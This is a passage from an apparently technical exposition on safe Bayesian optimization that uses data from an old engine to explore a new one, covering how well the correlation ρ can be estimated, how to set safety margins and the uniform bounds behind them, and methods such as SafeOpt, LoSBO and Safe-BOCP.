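A GP trained only on safe readings can miss a narrow unsafe strip. Suppose the old engine's log has noise-free safety values of 0.5 on both sides of such a strip, each 0.3 lengthscales from its middle, and none inside it. With a Matérn-5/2 kernel, the GP predicts 0.53 for the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The lower confidence bound is 0.24, so the middle counts as safe on the old engine, and also on the new one if ρ is close to 1. One reading from inside the strip would have prevented this error. That reading can come without harm from a simulator, or from existing records of an old prototype that engineers once ran too hot.

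The source data must also cover the regions that the engineer hopes to explore. In their tests with detached safe regions, Li and colleagues kept a randomly generated problem only if each of the target's safe regions overlapped a safe region of the source, and if the overlap covered more than 5% of the input space for at least two of them. Their results on these problems therefore apply when the safe regions of the source and target overlap in this way, which an engineer with a new engine cannot check beforehand.

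The number of source readings needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Each reading reaches 0.48 lengthscales, as worked out earlier, so covering a range of four lengthscales in each input takes 5 readings for one input, 36 on a square grid for two and 6,561 for four. Real problems need fewer because several neighbours contribute to each prediction and an input that barely affects temperature has a long lengthscale. On a two-input test function, Li and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at about 100 source readings.

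Sparse source data also make the systems harder to compare. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer*, subtract the source model's prediction from each target reading and treat the result as a noisy reading of the difference between the systems. The noise variance is the target's own plus the source model's variance at that setting, so a target reading gives little information about whether the systems differ where source data are sparse. Uncertainty about the source enters their bound on the loss from suboptimal queries as the ratio of target queries to source readings.

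### Why separate standardization distorts ρ

Hvarfner and colleagues at Meta tested how well a joint model recovers ρ for the rescaled source described earlier, whose true correlation with the target is 1. The target was the Forrester function, a standard one-input test function, and they took five target readings and four source readings. The usual ICM estimated a correlation of 0.88, just below the 0.89 that a setting with a source value of 1 needs to enter the safe set.

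Hvarfner and colleagues attribute part of the error in the estimate of ρ to standardizing each system by its own sample mean and standard deviation. With N₀ source readings, the relative standard error of the standard deviation is 1/√(2N₀), which is 35% for four readings and 3% for 500. They state that this causes a relative error of the same size in the estimate of ρ, even when the systems match perfectly.

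Their proof does not establish that figure. Dividing one system's readings by a constant cannot change its correlation with another system, and the scale error cancels in the proof's own formula for ρ, but the error later reappears without a derivation. The result also cannot be exactly right, because it would put the estimate above 1 about half the time.

An error in the mean is a more plausible cause, and Hvarfner and colleagues mention it too. If engineers measured the two systems at different settings, the sample means differ even if the underlying functions are identical, and subtracting each mean from its own system's data creates an offset between the functions. A model with a prior mean of zero treats this offset as a real difference between the systems, which lowers ρ.

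In safe exploration, this problem comes mainly from the target data. The proof assumes that the target has many more readings than the source, but in the engine benchmark it has far fewer. Seed data from cool settings can also have a mean and standard deviation far from those of the whole range, as in the example with the two identical engines.

### How many paired readings an estimate needs

Even with perfect standardization, a few readings do not determine ρ. Suppose engineers measure both systems at the same N settings and know every parameter of the model except ρ. Hvarfner and colleagues show that the variance of an unbiased estimate is then at least

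(1 − ρ²)² / (N(1 + ρ²)).

The bound follows from splitting the N pairs into N independent components. Without noise, each component contributes (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)² of Fisher information, the standard measure of how sharply data determine a parameter, and the variance cannot be lower than one divided by the total. At ρ = 0.5 the bound is 0.5625/(1.25N) = 0.45/N, so the standard error is at least √0.09 = 0.30 with five pairs and √0.0225 = 0.15 with twenty. For other correlations the smallest possible standard errors are:

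| True ρ | 5 pairs | 20 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A very similar source is fairly easy to recognize. The danger is mistaking a moderately similar source for a very similar one. With five pairs of source and target values and a true correlation of 0.5, an estimate of 0.8 is only one standard error too high. Using ranks instead of values does not help, because it raises the estimate's variance by about 10%.

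These standard errors are best cases because they assume the scales of the two functions are known. *Maximum likelihood estimation for a bivariate Gaussian process under fixed domain asymptotics* (Velandia, Bachoc and colleagues, 2016) shows that the variance approaches (1 − ρ²)²/N when the scales are also unknown. At ρ = 0.5, that raises the standard errors to 0.34 and 0.17.

The readings from the two systems also have to cover overlapping settings. If the old engine ran at one setting and the new engine at another, a difference in temperature may come from the settings instead of the engines. The model then has to use the kernel to separate the two effects, which works poorly when the settings are far apart.

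Hvarfner and colleagues add that pairs carry even less information under a GP, because neighbouring readings are largely redundant. By their bound, N pairs count as at most (D/ℓ)^d effective pairs, where D is the width of the measured region, ℓ the lengthscale and d the number of inputs. On a line five lengthscales long, a thousand pairs would count as about five. The bound cannot hold without noise, because Velandia and colleagues prove for the exponential kernel (the Matérn-1/2) that noise-free pairs within a fixed interval determine ρ to any precision, given enough of them. Even tiny changes between neighbouring settings are correlated across the two functions, and without noise each change can be observed.

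Real engines have noise, which hides small changes. The proof by Hvarfner and colleagues contains a formula for this case, in which each component contributes

u(1 + uρ²) / (1 − uρ²)²,

where u runs from 0 for a component lost in noise to 1 for one without noise. Take twenty settings spread over half a lengthscale of a single input, with both systems measured at each and a noise variance of 0.01. The components are roughly the average level of the readings, their slope, their curvature and ever finer detail. Level and slope stand out clearly, curvature has a u of about one half, and the rest is mostly noise. At ρ = 0.5, the twenty pairs together are worth between two and three noise-free ones, and the standard error is about 0.44 instead of 0.15.

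Hvarfner and colleagues estimated the correlations between the Forrester function and two sources, each with a true correlation of 0.8. They fitted the joint model to five target readings and four from each source, and repeated this 25 times with different measurement points. In one typical run, the estimates were +1.00 for one source and −0.95 for the other. Estimates often had the wrong sign or were stuck at +1 or −1. The likelihood, which measures how well each candidate pair of correlations explains the data, formed a broad ridge, so small differences in the placement of the points determined the location of its maximum.

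### Three remedies and how far they help

Hvarfner and colleagues propose three remedies, none of them new:

1. Fit each system's mean and scale together with the other parameters, instead of fixing them by standardization.
2. Restrict ρ to zero or more.
3. Measure the target at some of the same settings as the source.

They tested the third on two functions with five and six inputs. They used two sources with a true correlation of 0.8 and took eight readings from each source and eight from the target. They varied how many of the target readings were taken at the same settings as source readings, and ran each case ten times.

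| Test function | Shared settings | Mean estimate of ρ | Runs with a wrong sign | Runs with both estimates within 0.2 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 0 | 0.11 | 70% | 10% |
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 4 | 0.47 | 40% | 40% |
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 8 | 0.62 | 10% | 60% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 0 | 0.15 | 70% | 30% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 4 | 0.43 | 40% | 50% |
| Hartmann, 6 inputs | 8 | 0.49 | 30% | 50% |

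The percentages are coarse because they come from only ten runs, but the direction is the same on both functions. The mean estimate was still well below 0.8 even when all eight settings were shared.

Better estimates of ρ did not reliably improve optimization. In the benchmarks, versions with shared settings did not consistently beat those without, because each target reading taken at a known source setting leaves one fewer for testing a new setting.

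The first two remedies had mixed results. On five test functions with exactly rescaled sources, 12 readings per source and 99 repetitions, the textbook ICM did worse on the Hartmann functions than a GP that used target data alone. The versions with fitted means and scales caught up with the target-only GP there, while on the harder Ackley and Levy functions they narrowed the gap without closing it. These sources had a true correlation of 1, so matching the target-only GP is a weak result. (The textbook version in these tests standardized all systems together, so they do not test the claim about separate standardization. The paper is also inconsistent about whether this version allowed negative correlations.)

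Transfer did better on tasks built from real tuning data. On seven tasks from LCBench, a collection of neural-network tuning results, the sources were again rescaled copies of the target, and the ICM with both remedies had the best average rank, ahead of the target-only GP. On two image-classification tasks and the language-model task, where the sources were only correlated with the target, the repaired versions were among the stronger methods, but none was consistently the best.

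When Hvarfner and colleagues gave the model a source unrelated to the target, the version restricted to positive correlations produced correlation estimates that clustered at 0 and +1. The restriction rules out wrongly negative estimates, but the model can still treat an unrelated source as perfectly correlated with the target. This error wastes some queries in optimization, but it is more serious in safe exploration, where the model would accept settings as safe based on unrelated data.

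### Deciding whether to use a source at all

An engineer could instead test directly whether the source data improves predictions for the target, without using ρ. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) does this for linear models. It defines the transfer gain as the prediction error with target data alone minus the error after adding source data. It then adds source readings in chunks, only while a statistical test supports a positive gain.

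The simplest case shows the trade-off. Suppose the task is to estimate one constant from N₁ target readings, and N₀ source readings are available whose true value is off by b. Both have noise variance s². Pooling them reduces the noise but introduces a bias, and it pays if

b² < s²(1/N₀ + 1/N₁).

With 500 source readings and 20 target readings, the source may be off by up to 0.23 noise standard deviations and still help. With only five target readings, the limit rises to 0.45. A mediocre source is therefore most useful when target data are scarcest, which is also when b is hardest to estimate. The method of Cherkaoui and colleagues estimates the equivalent of b from the same few target readings, and measures the error on validation inputs drawn from the same distribution as the target data.

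*An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) notes that negative transfer has no rigorous definition, and suggests calling transfer negative when adding source data makes the chosen algorithm's results worse than using target data alone. The algorithm matters because a source that LMC could learn to ignore may do harm under HGP. In reinforcement learning, *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) reports that automatic source selection improved with more data. Selection made negative transfer rarer and milder than using every source did, but did not eliminate it. Safe exploration requires both preventing negative transfer and calibrating uncertainty after transfer, which *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) lists among the major open problems in transfer learning.

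A source with a low correlation to the target can still be useful, as with the squared source function described earlier. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) notes that many methods for combining low-fidelity and high-fidelity models assume correlations above 95%. Its test function is sin(2πx)·exp(−x), with sin(2πx) and exp(−x) as sources. Their correlations with the target are only 0.64 and 0.42, yet their product is exactly the target. Dropping such a source because of its low correlation wastes useful information but does no other harm.

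### Seed data test similarity in one place only

Hvarfner and colleagues placed their target readings across the whole input space. Safe exploration cannot start that way. Its seed data come from one small region that an expert trusts, so the engineer can test how similar the two systems are only in that region. The joint model then applies the resulting ρ everywhere, including the distant settings that the engineer wanted source data for. None of these papers mentions this consequence.

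In the engine benchmark, all twenty seed readings were taken at low speed (between −1 and −0.7 on the normalized scale) and low load (at most −0.5 on the same scale). Any initial evidence that the two engines' temperatures match therefore comes from low speed and load, while overheating is more likely near full load.

More seed readings from the same box would not solve this. Velandia and colleagues' result implies that even a short interval can determine ρ, but only because their model uses the same ρ everywhere. If the engines have a correlation of 0.95 at low load and 0.3 at full load, perfect seed data from low load will give 0.95. For a full-load setting with a source value of 1.5, the lower edge of the model's prediction is then 0.80, so the algorithm accepts the setting as safe, although its true chance of being safe is about 68%.

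HGP has the same weakness. If the difference between the engines is small and flat in the seed region, the fitted model will predict that it stays small elsewhere.

*R²-HGP* (2025), which transfers data between systems with different inputs, includes an example in which one of three sources is similar to the target except when the second input is large, where its trend is clearly different. A competing method that kept this source predicted values that were too low in that region. R²-HGP avoided the error by giving the source a weight of 0.0007, against 0.69 and 0.48 for the other two. However, it had training data that could reveal the mismatch. Seed data from only small values of the second input would not have shown that this source was the bad one.

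### Checks before the first query

The engineer can still check whether the source is good enough inside the seed region, and reject it if it fails even there. This check needs pairs of readings, one from each system at the same settings. If the source is a simulator or a machine that still runs, the engineer can measure it at the exact settings of the seed data, which gives twenty pairs without further readings from the new engine. If only an old log exists, some of the seed readings should repeat settings from the log that lie inside the trusted region. The pairs should be as far apart as that region allows, since pairs that are close together add little information.

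The engineer can use the pairs to plot the difference between the two systems against each input. A constant offset is fairly harmless if the model fits separate means. A difference that grows with load is more concerning, because it will probably keep growing beyond the range of the seed data. It also helps to compute the likelihood for a range of values of ρ instead of reporting only the best one. If 0.4 fits the data almost as well as 0.9, the similarity between the systems is still uncertain, and the safety margin has to allow for that.

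The second check is to hold out some seed readings and predict them twice, once with the source data and once without. If the source data makes the predictions worse, it should not be used to judge distant settings safe. Leaving out one reading at a time is a weak test, since nearby readings predict it well with or without the source data. Holding out all the readings at one end of the seed region is a stronger test because the model has to predict settings farther from its data, as it will during exploration.

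The engineer should also count how often the held-out safety value falls below the lower edge of its prediction. With a margin of 2, this should happen in 2.3% of cases, but twenty readings are too few to test such a small rate well. If the predictions were independent, the chance of seeing no such cases would be 36% at a true rate of 5% and 12% at a true rate of 10%.

All these checks compare the systems only within the seed region. If the new engine's cooling starts to fall behind only near full load, twenty readings at low load will all agree with the old engine's. Until the new engine has readings closer to full load, the reason to expect agreement there must come from other knowledge, such as that both engines have the same cooling system.

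## Setting the safety margin when similarity is uncertain

A correlation ρ of 0.5 may fit the seed data almost as well as 0.9. A larger safety margin can allow for this uncertainty, but it shrinks the safe set. The usual margin of 2 gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to, even when ρ is known exactly.

### What a margin of 2 promises

If the model is right, a setting that only just clears the safety margin has a 1 − Φ(β^(1/2)) chance of a violation, which is 2.275% for a margin of 2 (β = 4). This is the maximum for a single query, and many queries will be well below it. But acquisition functions favour uncertain settings, which tend to lie near the edge of the safe set.

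Suppose an algorithm makes 100 independent queries, all at that limit. The chance that all of them are safe is 0.97725^100, or about 0.10, so there is a 90% chance of at least one violation. With 200 queries, as in the engine benchmark, that chance is 99%. The same product holds exactly for queries on a single engine, even if the queries are not independent, when the readings are noise-free and the model is right, because the model recomputes the risk after every reading.

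To keep the chance of any violation in 100 queries below 5%, an engineer can allow each query a risk of 0.05%, which requires a margin of 3.29 standard deviations. The risks can be added up even if violations are not independent. The 5% bound also holds when an algorithm picks the settings, because its picks depend only on data the model already contains. The earlier warning about picked points matters when the model is wrong, for example because its kernel was fitted to only twenty readings. An algorithm that looks for promising settings near the limit can then pick ones where the model's uncertainty is too small.

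### Bounds that hold at every setting at once

Theoretical work on safe exploration usually asks for more than a low risk per query. A uniform bound requires the prediction to be accurate everywhere simultaneously:

P( |q(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β^(1/2)·σ(x) for all x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set is then really safe, including those the algorithm never runs.

For a finite pool of M candidates, it is enough to set

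β = 2 log(M/δ).

The chance that the function leaves the band at any one candidate is at most e^(−β/2), so the chance that it does so at any of the M candidates is at most δ. With the engine benchmark's 10,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, β is 24.4 and the margin is 4.94. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because β depends on the logarithm of M, so a hundred million candidates need a margin of 6.54. These figures cover one round of the loop. Covering all 200 rounds with the same total δ means allowing each round δ/200, which raises the margin for 10,000 candidates to 5.92.

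The next table compares several safety margins in two earlier examples. The first has a single reading of 1, with noise variance 0.01 and threshold 0. The second uses ICM at the distant setting, where the source's safety value is 1.5. The last row relates to a bound discussed below.

| Margin | What it provides if its assumptions hold | Reach of the safe set from one reading (lengthscales) | Smallest ρ that admits the distant setting |
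|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 2.3% risk per query | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 3.29 | At most 5% risk over 100 queries | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 4.94 | At most 5% risk that the model is wrong anywhere in a pool of 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 13.0 | At most 1% risk for a fixed function of RKHS norm 10 | none | 0.99 |

Raising the margin from 2 to 4.94 cuts the single-system reach to about a third. At the higher margin, a source with a correlation of 0.9 is no longer enough to allow exploration of the distant setting.

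### Constant margins and their lost guarantees

The probabilities so far are Bayesian, meaning that they treat the safety function as a random draw from the GP and average over all possible draws. SafeOpt's theory is frequentist, so it treats the function as fixed and only the measurement noise as random. Instead of a prior, it requires an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of size defined by the kernel. The norm is large for functions that vary more widely or more rapidly than is typical for the kernel.

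Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that all the implementations of this theory they knew of replaced the theoretical margin with a rule of thumb, commonly a constant 2, 3 or 4. (They write β for the margin itself, so their β = 2 corresponds to β = 4 here.) *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) is typical. It introduces the theoretical intervals, then states that a constant of 3 is enough in practice. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that such constants have worked in reported applications, but using them voids the theoretical guarantees. Engineers also can't find the right constant by trial and error, because the errors would be the safety violations they want to avoid.

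Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters by generating 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. They drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each function and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set. With a margin of 2, the function left the band somewhere for 27% of the data sets on average. This share had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe query.

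These functions are a hard test for a margin of 2 because a norm of 10 permits values as high as 10, whereas under a GP with prior standard deviation 1, most values lie between −2 and 2. The failure rates therefore do not apply to an engine whose temperature map resembles a draw from the prior. But an engineer with twenty readings from one corner cannot tell whether the engine's map does.

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes the margin from the theory. If the model's noise variance s² matches the real noise, the margin is

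B + √( log det(I + K/s²) + 2 log(1/δ) ),

where B is the limit on the norm and K the covariance matrix of the measured inputs. With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is at least 10 + 3.03 = 13.03, and it grows as data arrive. On the same function, Real-β-SafeOpt had no failures in 10,000 runs. But it had been given the true norm. When the experimenters told it that the norm was 2.5, there were 1,338 failures, or 13% instead of the permitted 1%.

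An engineer does not know the norm and has to guess a limit on it. Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive one from realistic prior knowledge. The safety guarantee fails if the guess is too low, but a guess that is too high may make the margin so wide that the safe set never grows. In the one-reading example, a margin of 13 would leave even the setting just measured outside the safe set.

Later work has tried to make the bounds tighter or more general. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) presents a tighter error bound for GPs with Gaussian noise, which enlarges the safe region. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Molodchyk, Leibold and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for other kinds of noise. Neither paper removes the problem specific to transfer, which is that the correlation between the systems is uncertain.

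### Allowing for an uncertain correlation

Lübsen and colleagues extended a method by Capone, Lederer and Hirche, who had widened the error bounds of a single-system GP to allow for uncertain lengthscales. In the extension, the task correlation matrix Σ is uncertain and everything else is known. For one source and one target, Σ has ones on the diagonal and ρ off it. The target and source together must be a draw from an ICM model, and some margin β^(1/2)(Σ) must already be valid for each possible Σ. The calculation then runs as follows:

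1. Choose a prior for Σ. Lübsen and colleagues use one with a single parameter, which favours high correlations when it is below 1 and low ones when it is above 1.
2. Draw many samples of Σ from its posterior, that is, in proportion to how well each candidate fits the prior and the data. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method, produces these samples.
3. Pick a matrix Σ′ on which to build the model, and a second matrix Σ″ that marks the edge of a confidence set around it. The set must contain a share 1 − δ of the posterior.
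4. Compute γ, the factor by which the model's standard deviation could be too small for some matrix in the set.
5. Compute λ, which allows for error in the model's mean.
6. Widen the margin with both factors.

To compare two matrices in steps 3 to 5, Lübsen and colleagues use h(Σ₁, Σ₂), the largest eigenvalue of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂. The confidence set consists of every Σ for which h(Σ′, Σ) is at most γ² = h(Σ′, Σ″). If the model built on Σ′ has variance σ², the model built on any other matrix in the set has a variance of at most γ²σ². For the mean, λ² is the largest value of h(Σ, Σ′) over the set, with the matrices in the opposite order.

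Their Theorem 4 combines the factors into a new margin,

λ · 2‖y‖/σ_n + γ · max β^(1/2)(Σ),

where y is the list of all readings from both systems, ‖y‖ the square root of the sum of their squares, σ_n the standard deviation of the noise, and the maximum runs over the confidence set. The uniform bound then holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ε), where ε is the failure probability of the original margin. If δ and ε are both 5%, that comes to 90.25%.

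**The factor γ for two systems.** With one source and one target, the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and

h(Σ′, Σ) = max{ (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ′), (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ′) }.

Suppose, as an illustration, that ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the model uses 0.9, the worst case is a true correlation of 0.5, and γ² = 0.5/0.1 = 5. If it uses 0.5, the worst case is 0.9, and γ² = 1.9/1.5 ≈ 1.27. An ordinary margin of 2 thus becomes 4.47 for the model built on 0.9, but only 2.25 for the one built on 0.5. Overestimating the correlation is much more costly than underestimating it, because the variance that the source leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches 1. (The cheapest choice in this range is ρ′ = 0.58, with γ² = 1.2.)

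However, the model built on 0.5 also starts with a larger standard deviation. At the distant setting with a source value of 1.5, the two effects cancel exactly:

| Model built on | γ² | Mean | Standard deviation σ | γσ | Lower edge with margin 2γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ′ = 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.97 | −1.20 |
| ρ′ = 0.9 | 5 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.97 | −0.60 |

Neither model admits the setting, but the model that assumes a correlation of 0.9 has the higher mean. Correcting only its standard deviation would let it admit any distant setting with a source value above 2.17. If the true correlation were 0.5, a setting with that source value would have only an 89% chance of being safe. A margin of 2 that allowed for every ρ in the range would require a source value of at least 3.46. The bound therefore needs the mean term as well.

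With 100 readings of unit variance and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ‖y‖ is about 10 and 2‖y‖/σ_n is about 200. Because λ is at least 1, the mean term alone puts the proved margin above 200 standard deviations. The margin is also larger for the model that did better on γ. When that model uses 0.5, λ² is 5 and the mean term is about 447.

No amount of data can make up for such a margin. A GP's mean is a weighted sum of the readings, so it can be no larger than ‖w‖·‖y‖, where w is the list of weights. The noise in those readings contributes σ_n²‖w‖² to the variance, so σ(x) is at least σ_n‖w‖. Together these give

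|μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·‖y‖/σ_n.

The mean term subtracts at least twice the right-hand side from the prediction, so the lower edge is never above −|μ(x)|. With a threshold of 0 or higher and a prior mean of zero, the proved rule therefore cannot admit any setting beyond the seed data unless the prediction and its uncertainty are both zero.

In their experiments, Lübsen and colleagues set λ to zero and β to 4. They explain that the full bound would be too conservative, and that the theorem guarantees safety for every task but only the real system has to be safe. They also adjusted the remaining parameters until optimization with target data alone was safe. The margin they tested was therefore 2γ, which no theorem covers, so their good results in simulation support this rule of thumb rather than the proved bound.

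### What a wider margin can and cannot cover

γ is still a useful rule of thumb because it makes the margin depend on how much the data reveal about the correlation. If an engineer knows only that ρ lies between 0 and 1, the model with the smallest γ uses ρ′ = 1/3 and γ² = 1.5. The margin rises from 2 to 2.45, and a distant setting needs a source value of 6.9 to count as safe. Such a value practically never occurs in a function with variance 1, so the source data open up no distant settings. Transfer resumes as the posterior for ρ narrows around a high value.

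The posterior can also narrow around the wrong value. For the two engines that match at low load but not at full load, many low-load readings might put ρ between 0.93 and 0.97. A model that uses ρ = 0.93 then has γ² = 1.02, so the margin barely changes and the model still wrongly accepts the full-load setting from that example as safe. The calculation allows for uncertainty about the value of ρ but assumes that ρ is the same at every setting.

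*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relies on target readings to correct such errors. Its algorithm, CoSBO, adds a collaborator's data to the model before running SafeOpt, and in one example these data create three separate safe regions. The paper argues that misleading collaborator data quickly lose influence as target readings accumulate, and it also proposes a safeguard. But the first query in a detached safe region is made before there are any target readings nearby, so the margin and the safeguard must already be right.

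### Later versions of the bound

The 2024 theorem takes the function β(Σ) as given. *An Analysis of Safety Guarantees in Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen and Eichler, 2025) derives β(Σ) from both Bayesian and frequentist perspectives.

In the frequentist version, the engineer can build the model on any correlation, without a posterior for ρ, but has to know the norms of the underlying functions. The margin has two parts. One is the norm multiplied by a factor that depends on the assumed correlation. For two systems that factor is 1/√(1 − ρ′), or 1.41 at ρ′ = 0.5 and 3.16 at ρ′ = 0.9. The other part allows for noise and, for N readings in total, equals

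√( N + 2√(N·log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) ).

For the 520 readings at the start of the engine benchmark and δ = 0.05, the term is 24.6 before adding the norm. The paper prints two versions of the term, and this is the smaller one. A large amount of source data therefore raises the margin, even though the data was meant to make more settings admissible. The norm causes the same problem as in Real-β-SafeOpt, and Lübsen and Eichler note that practitioners usually have to guess it.

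The Bayesian version starts from β = 2 log(M/δ) on a grid and adds an allowance for how the function might vary between grid points. The allowance depends on the grid spacing, how fast the kernel changes, and the steepest slope the function is likely to have. With several systems, these quantities depend on the correlation matrix, so Lübsen and Eichler take their largest values over a confidence set for that matrix. A finite pool like the engine benchmark's needs no such allowance. Both versions cover only the current round of the loop, though Lübsen and Eichler say the results extend easily to all rounds.

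These bounds assume ICM, and an extension to LMC followed in May 2026. The argument for γ carries over because a γ² that is large enough for each pattern's task matrix is also large enough for their sum. However, the resulting safety margin can be larger than necessary. Suppose the correlation between two engines' broad temperature patterns is between 0.9 and 0.95, while the correlation between their small ripples could be anything from 0 to 0.9. The broad pattern alone requires γ² = 1.03, but the ripples require 1.45, which then applies to the whole model however small the ripples are.

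### Safety from a known slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose deciding which settings are safe without the GP. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes the slope limit L from Sui and colleagues' safely reachable set, and that no reading is off by more than E. After a reading y, it adds every setting within a distance of (y − E − T)/L of the one just measured to the safe set. If both assumptions hold, every query is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The GP only chooses among settings already known to be safe, so a wrong ρ can waste queries but cannot cause an unsafe one. Engineers can therefore treat the GP's margin as a tuning parameter and change it during the run.

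The safe set usually grows more slowly with a slope limit than with the GP. For functions drawn from a GP with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and variance 1, the slope has a standard deviation of 1.29 per lengthscale. Setting the limit at three times that gives L = 3.87. With E = 0.2, settings up to 0.8/3.87 = 0.21 lengthscales from a reading of 1 then count as safe, compared with 0.37 for the GP with a margin of 2.

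LoSBO cannot use source data to enlarge the safe set, so it cannot reach detached safe regions. Source data can still improve the emission model and the choice of queries. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it sometimes does not, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

The engineer also needs a value for L. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it from the new engine would take queries that must be safe before L is known. Physical knowledge may supply a limit, such as how fast exhaust temperature can rise with load. If the engineer instead uses the steepest slope in the old engine's data, they are again assuming that the tasks are similar, though the assumption is weaker. The new engine's temperature map may be shifted or upside down relative to the old one, as long as it is no steeper. The limit on noise needs similar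 care because Gaussian noise has no largest value. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2.3% of readings are too high by more than 0.2.

### Safety from observed violations

Another approach adjusts the margin during the run. Researchers at King's College London developed Safe-BOCP, which uses online conformal prediction to keep the fraction of unsafe queries below a level chosen in advance, which must be above zero. They call the guarantee "assumptions-free" because it holds even if the GP is wrong about the function.

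Online conformal prediction in its usual form updates the margin m after each query:

m_(t+1) = m_t + η(e_t − α),

where e_t is 1 if query t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerated fraction and η the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.5, a violation raises the margin by 0.475 and a safe query lowers it by 0.025, so 19 safe queries cancel one violation. Adding up the updates over n queries shows that the fraction of unsafe queries equals

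α + (m_(n+1) − m_1)/(ηn).

If the margin stays bounded, the second term shrinks to zero and the fraction approaches α, for any function and no matter how misleading the source data are. The margin stays bounded if the algorithm switches to settings known to be safe once the margin gets large enough.

In a short run, the second term still matters. If the margin starts at 2 and can rise to 6, the fraction of unsafe queries after 200 queries may be as high as 0.05 + 4/100 = 9%, or 18 queries. The guarantee also does not restrict when unsafe queries occur, and a misleading source could cause several at the start, before the margin has grown.

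This method assumes that the engineer can observe violations and that the system survives them, rather than assuming that the two systems are similar. It suits a test bench that cuts the fuel as soon as the temperature passes a warning level below the point of damage. Because the margin increases only after a violation, the method does not suit an engine that a single overheated run would destroy.

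## Running the queries on the target system

With two joint models, source data and a safety margin, the algorithm can start choosing settings for the new engine. Li and colleagues use a loop with the same steps as the single-system loop. The source data enter only through the models, but they affect both which settings count as safe and which seem worth measuring.

### One pass through the loop

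In each pass, the algorithm fits the two joint models to all the source readings and the target readings so far, finds the safe set, and runs the new engine at the safe candidate with the highest score. It then adds the new readings to the target data and removes the measured candidate from the pool.

The score is the sum of the two models' entropies. Because entropy depends on the logarithm of the standard deviation, this is equivalent to ranking candidates by the product σ_f·σ_q, where σ_f and σ_q are the standard deviations from the emission and temperature models.

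The next table uses illustrative numbers to compare three candidates. The joint models use ICM, with a correlation of 0.95 for emissions and 0.9 for temperature. The threshold is 0, the margin is 2, and the source's safety value at the second candidate is 1.5.

| Candidate | σ_f | σ_q | Lower edge of safety prediction | log σ_f + log σ_q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the seed data | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −3.22 |
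| Far from the seed data, at a source reading | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.48 | −1.99 |
| Far from all readings | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

The algorithm measures at the second candidate because the third, which has a higher score, fails the safety test. Without source data, the second would also fail, and the algorithm would have to measure at the first, where it would learn little.

The source data also lower the second candidate's score, which would otherwise be 0. In general, the more the source data reveal about a setting, the less the algorithm learns by measuring there. This saves bench time if the model estimates the correlation correctly, but if it overestimates the correlation, the algorithm avoids the settings that would reveal the error. At an emission correlation of 0.99, σ_f at a source reading is only 0.14, so the algorithm rarely queries such settings.

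### Reusing the source computations

Fitting a joint model means trying many parameter values, and for each trial the computer has to factor Ω, the covariance matrix of all the readings. The standard method, Cholesky factorization, writes Ω as LLᵀ, with L triangular. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so the 500 source readings slow down every trial even though they never change.

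The faster version by Li and colleagues fits the source parameters to the source data before the run and then freezes them. The source block of Ω stays the same from then on, so the computer can factor it once and reuse the result, L₀:

L = [ L₀ , 0 ; (L₀⁻¹K₀₁)ᵀ , L₁ ].

L₁ is the factor of K₁₁ + s₁²I − (L₀⁻¹K₀₁)ᵀ(L₀⁻¹K₀₁), the covariance that the target readings still have once the source readings are known.

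With N₀ source and N₁ target readings, the cost of a factorization falls from O((N₀ + N₁)³) to O(N₀²N₁) + O(N₀N₁²) + O(N₁³). For 500 source and 220 target readings, that is

720³ ≈ 373 million, against 55.0 + 24.2 + 10.6 ≈ 90 million.

These formulas leave out constant factors, and the real saving is smaller. A Cholesky factorization of an n × n matrix takes about n³/3 operations, or 124 million for the full matrix. Skipping the source block saves 500³/3, or 42 million, about a third of the work.

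The measured saving is much larger. The next table gives the time in seconds to fit both models at the last refit of a run:

| Benchmark | Single-system method | Fast HGP | Full HGP | LMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input test function, 100 source readings | 4.7 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 21 |
| Prototype measured twice, 500 source readings | 4.7 | 9.6 | 125 | 616 |
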